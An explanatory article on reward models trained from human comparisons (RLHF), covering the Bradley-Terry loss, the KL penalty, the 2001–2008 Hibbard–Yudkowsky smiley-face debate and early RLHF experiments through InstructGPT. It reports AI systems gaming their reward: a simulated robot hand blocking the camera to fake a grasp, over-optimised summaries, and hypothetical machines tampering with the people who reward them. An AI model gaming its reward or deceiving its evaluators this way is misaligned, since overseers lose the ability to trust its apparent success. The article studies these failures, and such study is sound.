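# Reward models trained on human judgements, and their limits as a way to steer AI systems

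## How a second network learns to score the first

A reward model is a neural network that scores the outputs of another neural network. Developers train it on human judgements, most often records of which of two outputs a person preferred, and then train the other network to produce outputs that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) names OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude among the chat assistants that use it. A more recent example is the training recipe in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which includes a reward model that starts from a 72-billion-parameter language model and learns from pairs of answers that people had compared.

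Some of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. The network being trained is called the policy. Given a situation, it assigns a probability to each action it could take next. For a robot, the situation is a set of sensor readings and the actions are movements. For a language model, the situation is a prompt plus the text so far, and the actions are tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its output. The reward is a number assigned to what the policy did. The training algorithm lets the policy act, then adjusts the network's parameters so that actions that received higher rewards become more likely. The main difference from supervised learning, where a network learns to imitate examples, is that nobody has to show the policy a correct answer.

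Reinforcement learning works well where a reward is easy to compute. A chess program can get 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, but nobody has an equivalent formula for a good summary or a tactful reply. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures the task will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person wanted.

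Text raises the same problem. Researchers have long scored summaries with ROUGE, a formula that measures how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues compared ROUGE scores with people's choices between two summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The scores matched those choices about 57% of the time for summaries from a conventionally trained model, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, for summaries from their own, better model.

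People can often recognise a good summary without being able to define one, so their judgements can serve as a reward, but training needs too many scores for people to supply them all directly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained their policy on two million scored outputs. At a minute per output, one person would need more than sixteen years of full-time work to score them all. The researchers instead collected between 5,000 and 60,000 human judgements, depending on the task, trained a second network to predict them, and used that network to score the two million outputs.

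### Collecting the comparisons

The pipeline starts with a language model that has learned to write fluently by predicting the next token across a very large body of text. Developers usually fine-tune it first on examples of the behaviour they want. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts for this step when they built InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. One copy of the fine-tuned model becomes the policy, and another stays frozen as the reference model, which developers use to measure how far the policy has moved.

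Next, developers give the model a prompt, draw several outputs, and show them to raters, the people whose judgements become training data. The outputs differ because the model picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities. The question put to raters varies between studies. Stiennon and colleagues showed raters pairs of summaries from sources including the current policy, the initial policy and human writers. Ziegler and colleagues showed four outputs and asked for the best, which spreads the effort of reading the prompt over more options. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Those 36 pairs are far from independent evidence, however. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, and they had to process all the pairs from one prompt together.

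When raters compare outputs, they don't have to set a scale, as they would if they gave each output a mark out of ten. Christiano and colleagues and Ziegler and colleagues both report that people found it hard to give consistent absolute numbers. Two raters who agree entirely about which answer is better may still give different marks because they set the scale differently.

It is less clear whether networks also learn better from comparisons than from scores. Christiano and colleagues tested this by giving the reward model exact scores in place of comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari video games, neither format was consistently better. The main reason to use comparisons is therefore that people can make them reliably. However, a comparison doesn't record how much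 better the rater found the preferred answer.

### Turning choices into scores

The reward model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. Developers replace the last layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. The two networks can differ in size. InstructGPT's reward models had 6 billion parameters, while the largest policy had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues found that training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

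The raters' data contain no scores for this network to copy, only choices. The bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for paired comparisons. Suppose the reward model gives one output the score r₁ and another the score r₂. The probability that a rater prefers the first is then

P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

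The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as the first score rises further above the second. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, which uses the gap between two players' ratings to estimate how likely one is to beat the other. Economists call the same formula binary logit (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

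Training adjusts the network so that the choices raters actually made become probable under this formula. If r₁ now stands for the score of the output the rater chose, the loss for that pair, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂).

Suppose the chosen summary scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, which gives the rater's choice a predicted probability of 0.82 and a loss of 0.20. If the rater had chosen the other summary, the predicted probability of that choice would have been 0.18 and the loss 1.70. The strength of the correction to the score difference equals one minus the predicted probability of the rater's choice, so it is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. The network therefore changes little on pairs it already predicts well, and much more on pairs where it was confident and wrong.

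Raters sometimes click the wrong button, and they do so at some steady rate. The plain formula doesn't account for this, because its predicted chance of a rater choosing the worse output shrinks towards zero as the gap in scores grows. Christiano and colleagues allowed for these mistakes by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of choosing the better output at 95%, however large the gap.

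The loss depends only on the difference r₁ − r₂, so comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 100 to both scores in the example gives 102.0 and 100.5, and the probability is still 0.82. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general result that two sets of scores predict the same preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. So if an answer about tax law scores 2.0 and an answer about cooking scores 0.5, the tax answer is not necessarily better. Developers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both shifted the scores so that human-written outputs averaged zero. Because the raw score does not measure an output's worth, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model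 by how well it predicts comparisons it has not seen, how well its probabilities match observed frequencies, and how the resulting policy behaves.

The formula also assumes that one number per output can account for everybody's choices. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls this a strong assumption, and simple examples show why. If raters tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce the pattern. If half the raters strongly favour A and the other half strongly favour B, the fitted scores come out equal, just as they would if nobody had a preference. Adding more raters does not solve the problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* argues that the pooled score reflects a particular way of combining preferences, which depends on the sampling scheme, the choice model and the loss function, and that it should not be treated as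 a neutral "human preference".

### Training the policy on the scores

Once the reward model exists, developers freeze it and train the policy to raise its score. Almost always they add a counterweight. The quantity that training pushes up is

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model).

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. Here it is the average, over outputs the policy produces, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. The number β sets how strongly the divergence reduces the reward. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference model to produce some output, that output's reward drops by β × ln 10, or about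 2.3β.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its outputs close to the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are most trustworthy. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep passages coherent and on topic in their experiments on writing style, where raters judged only whether a passage was cheerful or vivid. Choosing β is partly guesswork. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. Repeated runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, so for some experiments they adjusted β during training to hold a chosen distance.

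The objective has an exact solution. Writing p₀(y) for the reference model's probability of an output y and r(y) for its reward, the ideal policy is

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each output keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives the first with probability 90% and the second with probability 10%, the reward model scores them 0 and 2, and β is 1. The first answer's weight is 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9, and the second's is 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.64, gives new probabilities of 55% and 45%. The second answer's probability has risen from 10% to 45%, but the first is still more likely despite its lower score.

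The new policy is the best available compromise between reward and penalty. It earns an average reward of 0.90 and incurs a penalty of 0.41, for a total of 0.49. Staying with the reference model would give a total of 0.20. Always giving the second answer would earn the full reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 2.30, for a total of −0.30. Lowering β to 0.5 weakens the penalty and raises the probability of the second answer to 86%, while raising β to 2 reduces it to 23%. An output that the reference model would never produce keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

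Nobody can compute the solution directly for real text, because Z is a sum over every possible output. Ziegler and colleagues' model had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its summaries could be up to 75 tokens long, so there were more than 10³⁵² possible sequences. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula so that Z cancels, which lets developers train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The older method uses a reward model and approaches the solution by trial and error.

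The usual algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. It samples outputs from the policy and compares each output's reward with the reward predicted by another network. It then raises the probability of tokens in outputs that scored better than predicted and lowers it for tokens in outputs that scored worse. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO's distinctive clipped objective, which removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a set proportion in one update.

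Best-of-n draws n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy's parameters. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, this is roughly equivalent to the KL-penalised solution. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula researchers commonly use for best-of-n's distance from the reference model, ln n − (n − 1)/n, can be far from the true value.

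### Going back to the raters

Training changes what the policy writes, but the reward model has learned only from the policy's earlier outputs. After enough updates, the reward model is scoring text unlike anything raters compared. The remedy is to collect comparisons of the new policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and continue. Christiano and colleagues found that when they gathered comparisons only at the start, the reward model captured just part of the true goal, and a policy that maximised this part could behave bizarrely.

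How often to collect new judgements and retrain the reward model is a practical matter. Ziegler and colleagues retrained theirs 19 times at regular intervals during a run. This helped with summaries but made no clear difference on the simpler style tasks, and it was awkward to operate. A bug in any part stopped the whole system, and by the time the researchers identified a careless rater, they might already have used that person's judgements in training. They recommended collecting judgements in large batches instead, and Stiennon and colleagues did so. Ouyang and colleagues say developers can repeat the cycle indefinitely, although most of their own comparisons came from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

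### Two places where error enters

Developers want good outputs, but the policy receives a score from a network that predicts what raters would choose. That score can be misleading because raters may choose a worse output, or because the network may predict their choice incorrectly.

The first gap is between what is good and what raters choose. Ziegler and colleagues compared their own choices with those of their hired raters on questions with four options, where guessing would produce 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with the raters only 38% of the time on cheerful writing and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts. Closer supervision helps. Stiennon and colleagues gave raters detailed instructions and regular feedback, and the raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of two-way choices, slightly more than the 73% agreement among the researchers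 themselves. But agreement with researchers is only a stand-in for quality. InstructGPT's raters were judging answers to other people's prompts and had to guess what those people wanted. When collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues told the raters to put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluation, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the researchers describe as what they really cared about. A reward model that predicted the training judgements perfectly would therefore have put helpfulness first.

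The second gap is between what raters choose and what the network predicts. Average accuracy can make this gap look small and hide consistent errors in one direction. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted raters' choices 72% of the time for raters whose data they were trained on, and 70% for other raters. Stiennon and colleagues tested for errors in a particular direction by having people improve summaries with small edits. When the edits made a summary shorter, human judges preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. The model had a stronger bias towards length than the raters did.

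More comparisons and larger networks slowly narrow the second gap but do not affect the first. In the same experiments, doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Lambert and colleagues prefer to treat a reward model as a target for optimisation and not as an accurate representation of human values, a distinction that matters most once training begins. Accuracy is measured on a fixed collection of outputs, but a policy in training moves towards whatever scores highest, including outputs that score highly by mistake. With enough optimisation, the score can keep rising after real quality has begun to fall, which researchers call over-optimisation.

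## A 2001 proposal to reward machines for human happiness

Sixteen years before Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on human comparisons, Bill Hibbard proposed something similar for machines far more capable than people. Hibbard, who worked on scientific visualisation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made the proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a column for the periodical *Computer Graphics*. He predicted that people would build intelligent machines within about a hundred years, and that one or a few very large ones would end up in constant contact with billions of people. He wanted the machines' basic motive to be what he called unconditional love for all humans.

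Hibbard proposed that engineers first train relatively simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire these trained recognisers into more complex machines as their reward, positive when people were happy and negative when they were unhappy. In today's terms, the simple machine is a reward model that engineers freeze after training, and the complex machine is the policy. Hibbard also wanted the complex machines to learn to predict future happiness, along with measures such as health and wealth, and to use those predictions as reward.

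In RLHF, a chat assistant's reward model scores the assistant's text. Hibbard's recogniser would instead score how people looked and sounded, so a machine could earn reward through anything that changed either. He also proposed nothing like the KL penalty.

### Learned values in place of laws

Hibbard contrasted his proposal with rules such as Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 science fiction story. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard objected that laws are always ambiguous, so somebody has to judge how they apply. He argued that the laws would protect nobody if machines judged their own cases, and that the complexity of the cases would overwhelm human judges. He compared laws to expert systems, programs that follow hand-written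 rules, and thought both failed because the world is too complex for any fixed list.

Hibbard argued that people have to learn legal judgement, and that learning needs a reward. He therefore wanted to build the protection into the reward. The reward would include nothing for the machine's own interests, because people would not understand the machine's thinking well enough to resolve any conflict between its interests and theirs.

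Hibbard saw that a badly chosen reward could be lethal. If the reward were average human happiness, a machine could raise it by causing the deaths of unhappy people. Suppose nine people have a happiness of 8 out of 10 and one has a happiness of 2. The average is 7.4, and it rises to 8 if the unhappy person dies. Hibbard preferred the model of a mother who values each of her children and concentrates on those who need her most. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), he suggested two adjustments along these lines. The reward would weight unhappiness more heavily than happiness, and it would keep counting people after their deaths, at the unhappiest possible value. If that value is 0, the death in the example lowers the average to 7.2.

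This blocks one way of getting a high score that Hibbard had foreseen, but the main objection to his proposal is that there may be others nobody has thought of.

### The smiley-face argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had been arguing with Hibbard on mailing lists since at least 2003. Hibbard's *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) quotes an early version of Yudkowsky's objection, that a euphoria drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy the reward. By 2006 Yudkowsky had replaced the mannequins with molecular smiley faces that covered the galaxy. He set out the reasoning in full in an August 2008 essay, *Magical Categories*.

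It begins with the fact that labelled examples don't settle how to classify every other image. Four pixels, each black or white, can form 16 images, and there are 65,536 ways to divide those into smiles and non-smiles. If someone labels ten of the images, each of the other six could still be classified either way, so 64 divisions agree with every label. Yudkowsky's own example is a black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ such images, and the number of ways to divide them is 2 raised to that number. No realistic collection of photographs could narrow the possibilities down to one. How a network classifies a new image therefore depends partly on its inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some generalisations over others. That bias may not match what the labellers had in mind.

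Yudkowsky then imagines a training set of photographs, with human smiles as the positive examples and frowns, cats, a boat and a car as the negative ones. One concept that fits these examples covers only human smiles, while another also covers molecule-sized models of a smiling face. The training set contains no such models, so it cannot distinguish between the two concepts. Yudkowsky argues that people reject the tiny faces at once because they know what they want the machine to achieve, and that the photographs don't contain this information.

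While the machine is weak, tests don't reveal the difference between the two concepts, because it can only produce smiles by pleasing people and both concepts lead to the same good behaviour. Once it can build things molecule by molecule, it can also make the tiny faces. If its reward grows with the number of smiles and the tiny faces count, producing them takes far fewer resources than making people happy for the same reward, so the highest-scoring plan is to make as many tiny faces as possible.

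Yudkowsky also raises an objection that would apply even if the learning went perfectly. If the recogniser accepted exactly the facial expressions that Hibbard would call smiles, a sufficiently powerful machine could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies.

### Did the tank classifier exist?

Yudkowsky tells a story about the US Army to show how a network can learn the wrong concept. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 photographs of trees alone. The network then correctly classified another 100 photographs that they had held back. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

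Yudkowsky writes that he never found an original source and that the story "might or might not be fact", but it is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation on the website Gwern.net, collects versions going back to the early 1990s, and none of them leads to a first-hand report. The versions differ on the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the tanks appeared in sun or cloud. The likely origin is a comment by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin at a talk in the early 1960s. He suggested that the network being discussed had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, and there is no sign that anyone confirmed this. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs at about that time, but their 1964 paper reports no such failure. An earlier report from the same research describes a processing step that removes absolute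 brightness from the images.

Similar mistakes do happen. The same investigation quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. The classifier learned to distinguish the classes by the patterns of bubbles, which differed from day to day, rather than by the insects.

Even if the tank story were true, it would support only the first part of Yudkowsky's argument. In the story, a network misclassifies new photographs, and the Pentagon quickly finds out. The smiley-face scenario is dangerous because a second machine searches for whatever the network scores most highly, and the tank story has no such machine.

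### What Hibbard changed

In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email of 5 June to several mailing lists, Hibbard (2006) made three complaints about a draft of Yudkowsky's argument. He said he had never suggested that his recogniser should use neural networks like the army's. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and tiny smiley faces would not fool it. He also said that his 2004 paper had replaced the 2001 idea, so Yudkowsky should criticise the newer one.

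The newer design has two sets of learning processes. One set learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded by agreement from the people it currently recognises as human. The other learns how to act, and is still rewarded for human happiness, as recognised by the first set.

Hibbard made this change because he expected the world to keep changing, especially because of intelligent machines. People might even take on new physical forms, which a fixed recogniser might not identify as human. The design is somewhat like the later practice of retraining reward models on fresh comparisons.

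Yudkowsky (2006), in a reply on 12 June, saw no relevant difference between the two versions. He wrote that if the recogniser learns from agreement, the equivalent of the smiley faces is a mass of molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" He also distinguished between telling two things apart and classifying them as somebody wants. A superintelligence could easily tell a human smile from a molecular one because they look different, but he argued that extra computing power would not determine whether it put them in separate categories. A neural network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake about the tanks if it had learned from the same photographs.

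In a further message on 15 June, Hibbard (2006) repudiated the hard-wired recogniser but kept collective long-term human happiness as the basic reward. He pointed out that people agree on most classifications, and argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to agree with them if agreement were the reward for learning classifications. Almost everybody agrees that a molecular smiley face isn't human. He thought Yudkowsky's scenario was inconsistent, because it assumed a system intelligent enough to rule the world but unable to tell a smiley face from a person.

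### Three questions the two men ran together

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether a recogniser can learn the right concept, whether the more powerful machine would act on that concept or only on the score, and whether happiness is the right thing to reward.

Hibbard has the better case on whether a recogniser can learn the concept, at least for familiar situations. Yudkowsky's counting argument proves that examples alone can't determine a concept, but real learning methods may have inductive biases close enough to ours to choose a good one. Later evidence is fairly encouraging. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros in which a car classifier's accuracy fell from 57% to 36% on a different collection of photographs. Despite this large drop, the classifier had clearly learned something about cars. The accuracy of InstructGPT's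 reward models is also encouraging.

Unfamiliar situations also pose a problem. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long legal dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody in ancient Greece had faced that question. Hibbard accepted that some cases are ambiguous and claimed only that a machine would follow the human consensus where one exists. But a superintelligence would probably create many situations on which humans have no consensus.

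Hibbard's reply is much weaker on what the more powerful machine would do. In the 2001 design, that machine's reward comes from a relatively simple recogniser that engineers have fixed in advance. The superintelligence could understand human happiness far better than the recogniser does, but that understanding would not change the score. If the recogniser scores a tiny face highly, training strengthens whatever behaviour produced it. Yudkowsky's scenario is therefore consistent, because the recogniser makes the mistake, not the highly intelligent system.

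Hibbard answered that the recogniser would be better than human too. But the powerful machine would produce some things because the recogniser overrated them, and the recogniser would have to be accurate even about those. The 2004 design offers more protection, since people can keep correcting the recogniser, but it is circular, because anyone the recogniser classifies as human then helps to train it. If it ever classified the molecular speakers as people, the sounds they made would reinforce the error.

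Yudkowsky has the better argument here, assuming the machine searches for whatever scores highest. But training a system on a reward doesn't establish that it will pursue the reward for its own sake, and researchers began to test directly whether it does only much later.

Both men make a valid point about whether happiness is the right target. A machine that measures happiness through people's expressions can improve the expressions without improving anyone's life, as in Yudkowsky's examples of permanent smiles and a euphoria drug. A milder form of the problem arises when developers reward a system for signs of approval, as OpenAI did in 2025 with ChatGPT users' thumbs-up ratings.

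But Yudkowsky's criticism addressed only part of Hibbard's proposal. The passage he quotes from the 2001 column stops just before Hibbard brings in predictions of future happiness, health and wealth. The 2004 paper gives long-term happiness heavy weight to stop machines from providing immediate pleasure that leads to later misery. Hibbard had also answered the drug example in 2003, writing that an intelligent machine would associate happiness with family, friends, freedom and a meaningful vocation, and unhappiness with drug addiction. He valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

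This describes a person well, but it assumes that the machine would value what the voice expresses. A machine rewarded only for the sound could learn the same facts about family and friendship and use them only where they were the easiest way to produce the sound. Long-term happiness is a better target, but a drug that gave lasting contentment with no later misery would still satisfy it, and many people would refuse to live that way.

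Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), discusses Yudkowsky's concerns at greater length and credits him as a leader in warning that machines could cause harm by following simple instructions. The book still proposes that machines learn human values statistically, although Yudkowsky had argued that learning from human-labelled data could not solve the problem. It also discusses "corrupting the reward generator", in which a machine gains reward by interfering with the humans who provide it. To prevent this, Hibbard proposes evaluating outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another. If outcomes are judged from the perspective of people as they were before the machine acted, the machine gains nothing by making people easier to please afterwards.

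## From simulated robots to chat assistants, 2017 to 2022

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued mostly from thought experiments. Meanwhile, other researchers had begun to train small systems on human ratings and rankings, and in 2017 Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, scaled up the idea. The closest earlier systems controlled machines with about four degrees of freedom, and their designers had chosen by hand which features the reward could depend on. The 2017 team wanted to train simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, as well as systems that played video games from the images on the screen. Learning such tasks can take thousands of hours of practice.

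### Comparing two-second clips

The policy starts by acting at random. From time to time a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and chooses the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The reward model scores every moment in a clip, and the sum of those scores replaces r₁ or r₂ in the Bradley-Terry formula. Choices between whole clips can therefore train the model to reward individual actions. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the researchers discard pairs marked "can't tell".

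To check whether the reward model had learned the right goal, the researchers used tasks that already had a reward and hid it from the policy. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens. They also removed the signals marking the end of an episode, because a robot whose trial stops when it falls over can learn from this alone that falling is bad. They then graded each policy on the hidden reward and compared it with policies trained directly on that reward, and with policies trained on the choices of a simulated rater that always picked the clip with the higher reward.

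On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this was because the reward model rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before success, which makes learning easier. Human comparisons were between half as efficient as simulated ones and equally efficient, depending on the task. The exception was a four-legged robot called Ant, where human comparisons worked clearly better, apparently because the raters had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

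Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. With 3,300 simulated comparisons, the policies matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, while on Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never matched it. Human comparisons usually did about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. In Q*bert, the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the policy trained on human comparisons did better than the same algorithm trained on the real score. A policy that moves at random rarely overtakes another car, so it can learn little from the score. The raters, however, rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

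This evidence has weak points. The results with human feedback come from a single run per task, while those with simulated feedback are averages over several. For two of the robotics tasks, one of the researchers gave the feedback because time was short. The raters also followed instructions rather than their own preferences. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were told to favour the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break near-ties by height. Atari raters had to play the game for five minutes and then follow a short list of good and bad events. The experiments therefore tested whether a network can recover a known goal from comparisons, not whether people's own preferences make a good goal.

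But recovering a goal from so little human feedback was new. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and a task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated a cost of about $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already similar, there was little to gain from reducing the number of comparisons further.

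*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) later combined comparisons with recordings of expert play. The policy first learned to imitate the expert, then improved with the help of a reward model trained on both kinds of data.

### A backflip and a misleading camera angle

The method is most useful where no reward exists. In the best-known example, Christiano and colleagues taught Hopper to flip backwards, land upright and repeat, using 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour. They also taught a two-legged robot to run on one leg and an Enduro car to keep level with the traffic. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the work, compares the backflip with one learned from a hand-written reward. Writing that reward took two hours, and the authors thought the resulting flip was much less elegant.

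DeepMind (2017) announced that half an hour of feedback from a non-expert was enough in some cases, and gave the backflip as an example. But according to the paper, the authors provided the feedback for the backflip.

One failure in this work occurred when the researchers gathered all their comparisons at the start of training and never refreshed them. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept the ball in play in extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The comparisons came from the simulated rater, which never makes a mistake, so the failure was caused by outdated comparisons and not human error.

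OpenAI describes the other failure, which does not appear in the paper. A robot was supposed to grasp objects, but its policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object. To the people judging clips from that camera's view, the robot appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

Fresh comparisons would have corrected the Pong policy, but they would have made the robot hand worse, because the evaluators would have kept approving the false grasp. The reward model was correctly predicting the evaluators' mistaken choices. The fix for the robot hand worked because the researchers knew what a real grasp was and could see what had misled the evaluators. They had avoided a related problem in the other robotics tasks, whose standard versions penalise large motor forces. Nobody can see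 those forces in a video, so the researchers removed the penalty before asking people to compare clips.

### Summaries that people preferred to the originals

Summaries were a harder test because they have no hidden score. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to summarise in 2019, it mostly copied sentences from the source. Their raters liked this, but the researchers didn't. Stiennon and colleagues responded by supervising raters more closely and using larger models and more data. They defined a good summary as one that, in their own judgement, faithfully conveys the post to somebody who can't read it. They hired raters because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves.

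"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) used posts from Reddit, a discussion site where people often end a long post with their own short summary. The researchers kept 123,169 of about three million posts, all with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They did not train on the more popular collection of news articles because their raters preferred an article's first three sentences to its human-written summary, so a policy could do well by copying those sentences. They released 64,832 comparisons between summaries.

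The main measure was how often people preferred a model's summary to the one the poster had written. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better than both.

Some of this advantage came from length, since the feedback-trained models had learned to write longer summaries within the limit. Correcting for length lowered the preference for these models by about five percentage points, to about 65% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. At that size, length explained roughly a third of the gap between feedback training and imitation. The rest seems to reflect better summaries, particularly their coverage of important information. In one example, a young man asks for advice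 before a first date at the beach. His own summary says he is terrified and asks what to bring. The feedback-trained model's summary adds that he is cycling there and that he is excited as well as nervous.

However, the posters' summaries were not a very high standard. Raters gave seven out of seven to 23% of them, 20% of those from the 6.7-billion-parameter imitation model, and 45% of those from the feedback-trained model of the same size. The policy also summarised news articles nearly as well as humans did, despite never having trained on them, which is a stronger sign that it had learned something general. But when Stiennon and colleagues optimised policies much further for the reward model's score, the summaries got worse.

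### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to almost anything a user might ask for. Most of their prompts came from OpenAI customers who were trying earlier versions of the model on a web page called the Playground. Customers saw a notice that OpenAI might train on their data. Almost half the prompts were requests to write something, and others were requests for answers to questions, ideas, conversation or rewriting. More than 96% were in English. The researchers trained the reward model on rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts, and used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels for the reinforcement learning.

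Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, which made it rather easy to beat. Giving GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples reduced InstructGPT's win rate to 71%.

Neither comparison shows how much the reward model contributed, because InstructGPT had also learned from human-written answers. A better comparison is with a 175-billion-parameter model that had learned from those answers but had no reinforcement learning. InstructGPT won that comparison about 73% of the time. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the largest model together took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

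Accuracy improved too, though less evenly. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although the smallest model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer. Without that request there was no clear difference, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that, in most cases, they followed instructions even when the result could cause harm.

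A minor fault in InstructGPT shows how instructions to raters can affect a policy's behaviour. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could predict this accurately, listed several relevant factors and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might break. The researchers had told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty. They suspect that the reward model therefore learned to score hedged answers higher in general, even when the question was easy.

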